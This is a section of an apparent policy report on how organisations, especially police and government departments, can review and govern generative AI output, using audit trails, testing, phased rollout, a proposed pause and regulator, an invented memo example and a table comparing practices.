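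The audit trail should include that text, the instructions, the model's first draft and the name of the person who approved the result. California already requires police to keep the first draft. None of the research described here shows that keeping an audit trail makes the finished work more accurate.

Disclosing drafts can add considerable work and damage a sound case. Calder and colleagues quote the evaluation of the Hertfordshire trial, which found that police had to disclose every version of the transcripts and statements that officers produced with the tool. This meant more work for disclosure officers and prosecutors. If a model invents a description and the officer deletes it, the defence could still use the draft to suggest that the witness first gave a different account. A trail showing which words came from the model, or a recording of the interview, would make that argument harder.

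Hopkins wants each approval tied to a specific version, so that nobody can replace a checked document unnoticed. Software can do this easily with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters a character. The system stores the code when the reviewer signs and blocks the sending of any file whose code differs. Such a check might have stopped the Florida lawyer's uncorrected draft from reaching the court. It would not catch a document that the reviewer approved without reading.

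### Deciding where models belong

Human review cannot make up for a tool that is unsuited to its task, so an organisation should test the tool on that task before using it. The Carnegie Mellon team produced police reports with three kinds of generative AI and found that error rates differed between products and between types of report. A vendor's accuracy figure for traffic collision reports is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on assault reports. In one assault case, the generated report stated that the victim had refused to go to a medical facility, when the input recorded only that the victim had not gone.

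Summaries have no agreed right answer to test against, and Relins and Birks think the same is true of most of what officials now ask of language models. Testers can work around part of this difficulty. They can list the facts that any acceptable summary must contain and count how many are missing, or have experts compare drafts blind, as Colorado did with its questions for benefit claimants. The Colorado trial's results were less favourable than a survey of its users would have suggested.

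The Federation of American Scientists recommends introducing tools in phases, beginning with reports where errors are less likely or less harmful, such as traffic incidents, and perhaps with officers who are already comfortable with the technology. Each expansion should wait for an assessment of the last phase. Starting with these officers is easier, but it makes the results less useful because they may use the tool better than their colleagues will. A phased rollout can also become a formality if the agency has already made its decision. To prevent this, the agency should write down in advance what result would make it stop.

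Relins and Birks recommend preferring narrow tools, which do one defined task with a measurable error rate. An agency that chose a general-purpose model instead would have to document why no narrow tool would do. They classify a tool by the model inside it, so an app that only writes witness statements still counts as general-purpose if it runs on a large language model. This rule helps buyers because a tidy interface can make an untested model look like a specialised product.

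Narrow tools need suitable data and specialist developers, and Relins and Birks accept that a practical one often won't be available. They also acknowledge that narrow tools have a poor record in criminal justice. Detroit police used one, a facial recognition system, and still arrested the wrong man. Knowing a tool's error rate protects people only if officials act on it. Still, some tasks, such as looking up a football fixture, don't need a language model.

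Relins and Birks's most ambitious proposals are a regulator and a pause on police's operational use of general-purpose AI. The pause would last until researchers had developed methods for evaluating the AI on particular policing tasks and produced enough findings to describe how it behaves there. Relins and Birks answer the objection that all AI involves uncertainty by arguing that a facial match comes with a known error rate and a history of documented failures, whereas nobody has yet characterised the uncertainty in a model-written intelligence assessment. They also argue that evaluation should come before adoption, because a force will find it very hard to give up a tool once it has spent the money, promised the savings and let staff come to depend on it.

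One argument against a pause is that police would lose the benefits of AI. A Federation of American Scientists memo warns that agencies that avoid AI altogether give up any chance of these benefits. It cites a survey in which 62 per cent of officers reported spending more than two hours a day on reports, so even a modest saving would free a lot of time. The argument is weaker for report writing, since the Manchester trial found no significant saving, and stronger for searching weeks of video that nobody would otherwise watch.

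A pause could also prevent some of the research needed to decide when to lift it. The officers in Manchester were writing real reports, and a laboratory exercise would not have shown how the tool affected an ordinary shift. An exemption for controlled trials would solve this, provided that agencies did not label any new purchase a trial. A pause also would not stop officers from using public chatbots on their own. The Copilot search at West Midlands Police was apparently unauthorised, and banning a supervised tool may push some users towards an unsupervised one.

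The pause could also be hard to end. Relins and Birks call the required evidence "a concrete and achievable standard", but they argue that most of these tasks have no settled standard of success. If none of the tasks has one, the pause might never end. If some do, police could resume using language models for those tasks one at a time, which would be much like a strict phased deployment. A pause is easiest to defend for intelligence assessments, where a reviewer may have to repeat the analysis to find an omission, but hard to defend for a tool that finds a passage in a policy manual and shows it to the officer.

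Relins and Birks propose a body to decide when the evidence is good enough. It would be independent of vendors, police forces and the parts of government that have promised savings from AI. It would have technical expertise, published methods, and the power to authorise uses, attach conditions and withdraw approval. They point to partial precedents, including the EU's rules for high-risk systems, Singapore's AI Verify testing programme, national AI safety institutes and the UK's new Police.AI, but no existing body has all these features.

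The Federation of American Scientists prefers a research programme in the US Justice Department that would test products and publish the results, but leave the choice to local agencies. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, and roughly three-quarters of them have fewer than 25 officers, so most could not do the testing themselves. Published results would help police chiefs who want to choose well, but would not by themselves restrain a chief who had already promised that a product would save money.

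A regulator could do that, but it would also have to test each new version of a model. Relins and Birks say that approval of one version gives the public no information about the next. If testing took three months and a supplier replaced its model every six months, the approved version would be the latest one only half the time. Forces might also treat official approval as proof that each draft was right, and let it replace rigorous review.

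### One memo from draft to signature

In an invented example, a department prepares a memo on whether to close a local benefits office that costs £180,000 a year. It had tested its drafting tool on 50 old memos before letting staff use it.

The analyst reads the file and writes down a provisional view before opening the tool. She would close the office, but only if the telephone service can take over the office's identity checks. She then gives the model the documents and asks whether to close the office, keep it or reduce its hours, without mentioning her own view. The system saves the model's first draft and the text it received.

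The draft recommends closing the office because monthly visits have fallen by 40 per cent, from 2,000 to 1,200. The link leads to the right table, and the figures match. But according to a note under the table, the office cut its opening from five days a week to three during the same period, so visits per opening day have not fallen. The analyst corrects the draft and records why. She has checked the cost figure against the accounts, and records that as her reason for accepting it. From the list of uncited documents, she adds a survey in which 30 per cent of visitors said they could not use the online service.

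A colleague then spends 45 minutes building the case for keeping the office. He calls the telephone service and learns that it cannot check identity documents, so the analyst's own condition for closure is not met. The memo's recommendation is now to keep the office open three days a week until another service can do the checks.

The director accepts no more than four memos a day, and some are copies of old memos, with errors added deliberately. She reads this memo and the opposing case, opens the sources for the visits and identity checks, and signs. The system will send only the version she signed. At the end of the year, the memo may be one of 60 that an auditor checks against their sources.

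Suppose the old process took six hours of reading, three hours of writing and 20 minutes of the director's time. In the new process, the reading still takes six hours, the provisional view and the drafting take ten minutes each, checking the draft takes an hour, and corrections and written reasons take 20 minutes. The colleague spends 45 minutes and the director 30. The total falls from 9 hours 20 minutes to 8 hours 55 minutes, so the department saves 25 minutes, before counting its share of the testing and auditing, and gets a better recommendation. Most of the improvement comes from opening a table and making a phone call, which would also improve a memo written without a model.

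### The practices compared

An asterisk means that none of the studies above tested the practice's effect on work with language models, although some organisations already use it.

| Practice | Failure addressed | Strength of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional view first | Adopting the model's view | Mixed: no overall gain in a trial with 70 doctors | About a minute per short case, much more for a long file |
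| Reasons for agreement and disagreement* | Agreeing by default | Weak: related experiments only | A few minutes, and some irritation |
| Questions about a plan's assumptions | Accepting a plausible plan | Limited: one experiment with 214 people | Little extra effort |
| Assigned opponent* | Confirmation bias | Very weak | Up to an hour of an expert colleague's time |
| Workload limits* | Rushed review | Moderate: patent examiners | Delay or more staff |
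| Planted errors* | Inattention | Moderate for measuring review, weak for improving it | Writing realistic errors and keeping them out of real files |
| Random audits* | Errors that survive approval | Sound statistics, but no published effect on quality | About 20 hours for 60 items |
| Links to sources | Claims that are hard to trace | Mixed: citations can also make wrong answers convincing | Time to open and read the passages |
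| Audit trail with first draft* | No record of who or what made an error | Weak for accuracy, though useful in a dispute | Storage and disclosure work |
| Testing on the actual task | Unsuitable tools | Good: Colorado's trial corrected a favourable impression | Staff time and a later start |
| Preference for narrow tools* | Unknown error rates | Moderate: errors are measurable, but misuse continues | Data and specialist developers |
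| Pause in operational policing* | Adoption before evidence | Argument only | Lost benefits and possible unofficial use |
| Independent body* | Buyers who cannot or will not test | Argument and partial precedents | Public money and slower approval |
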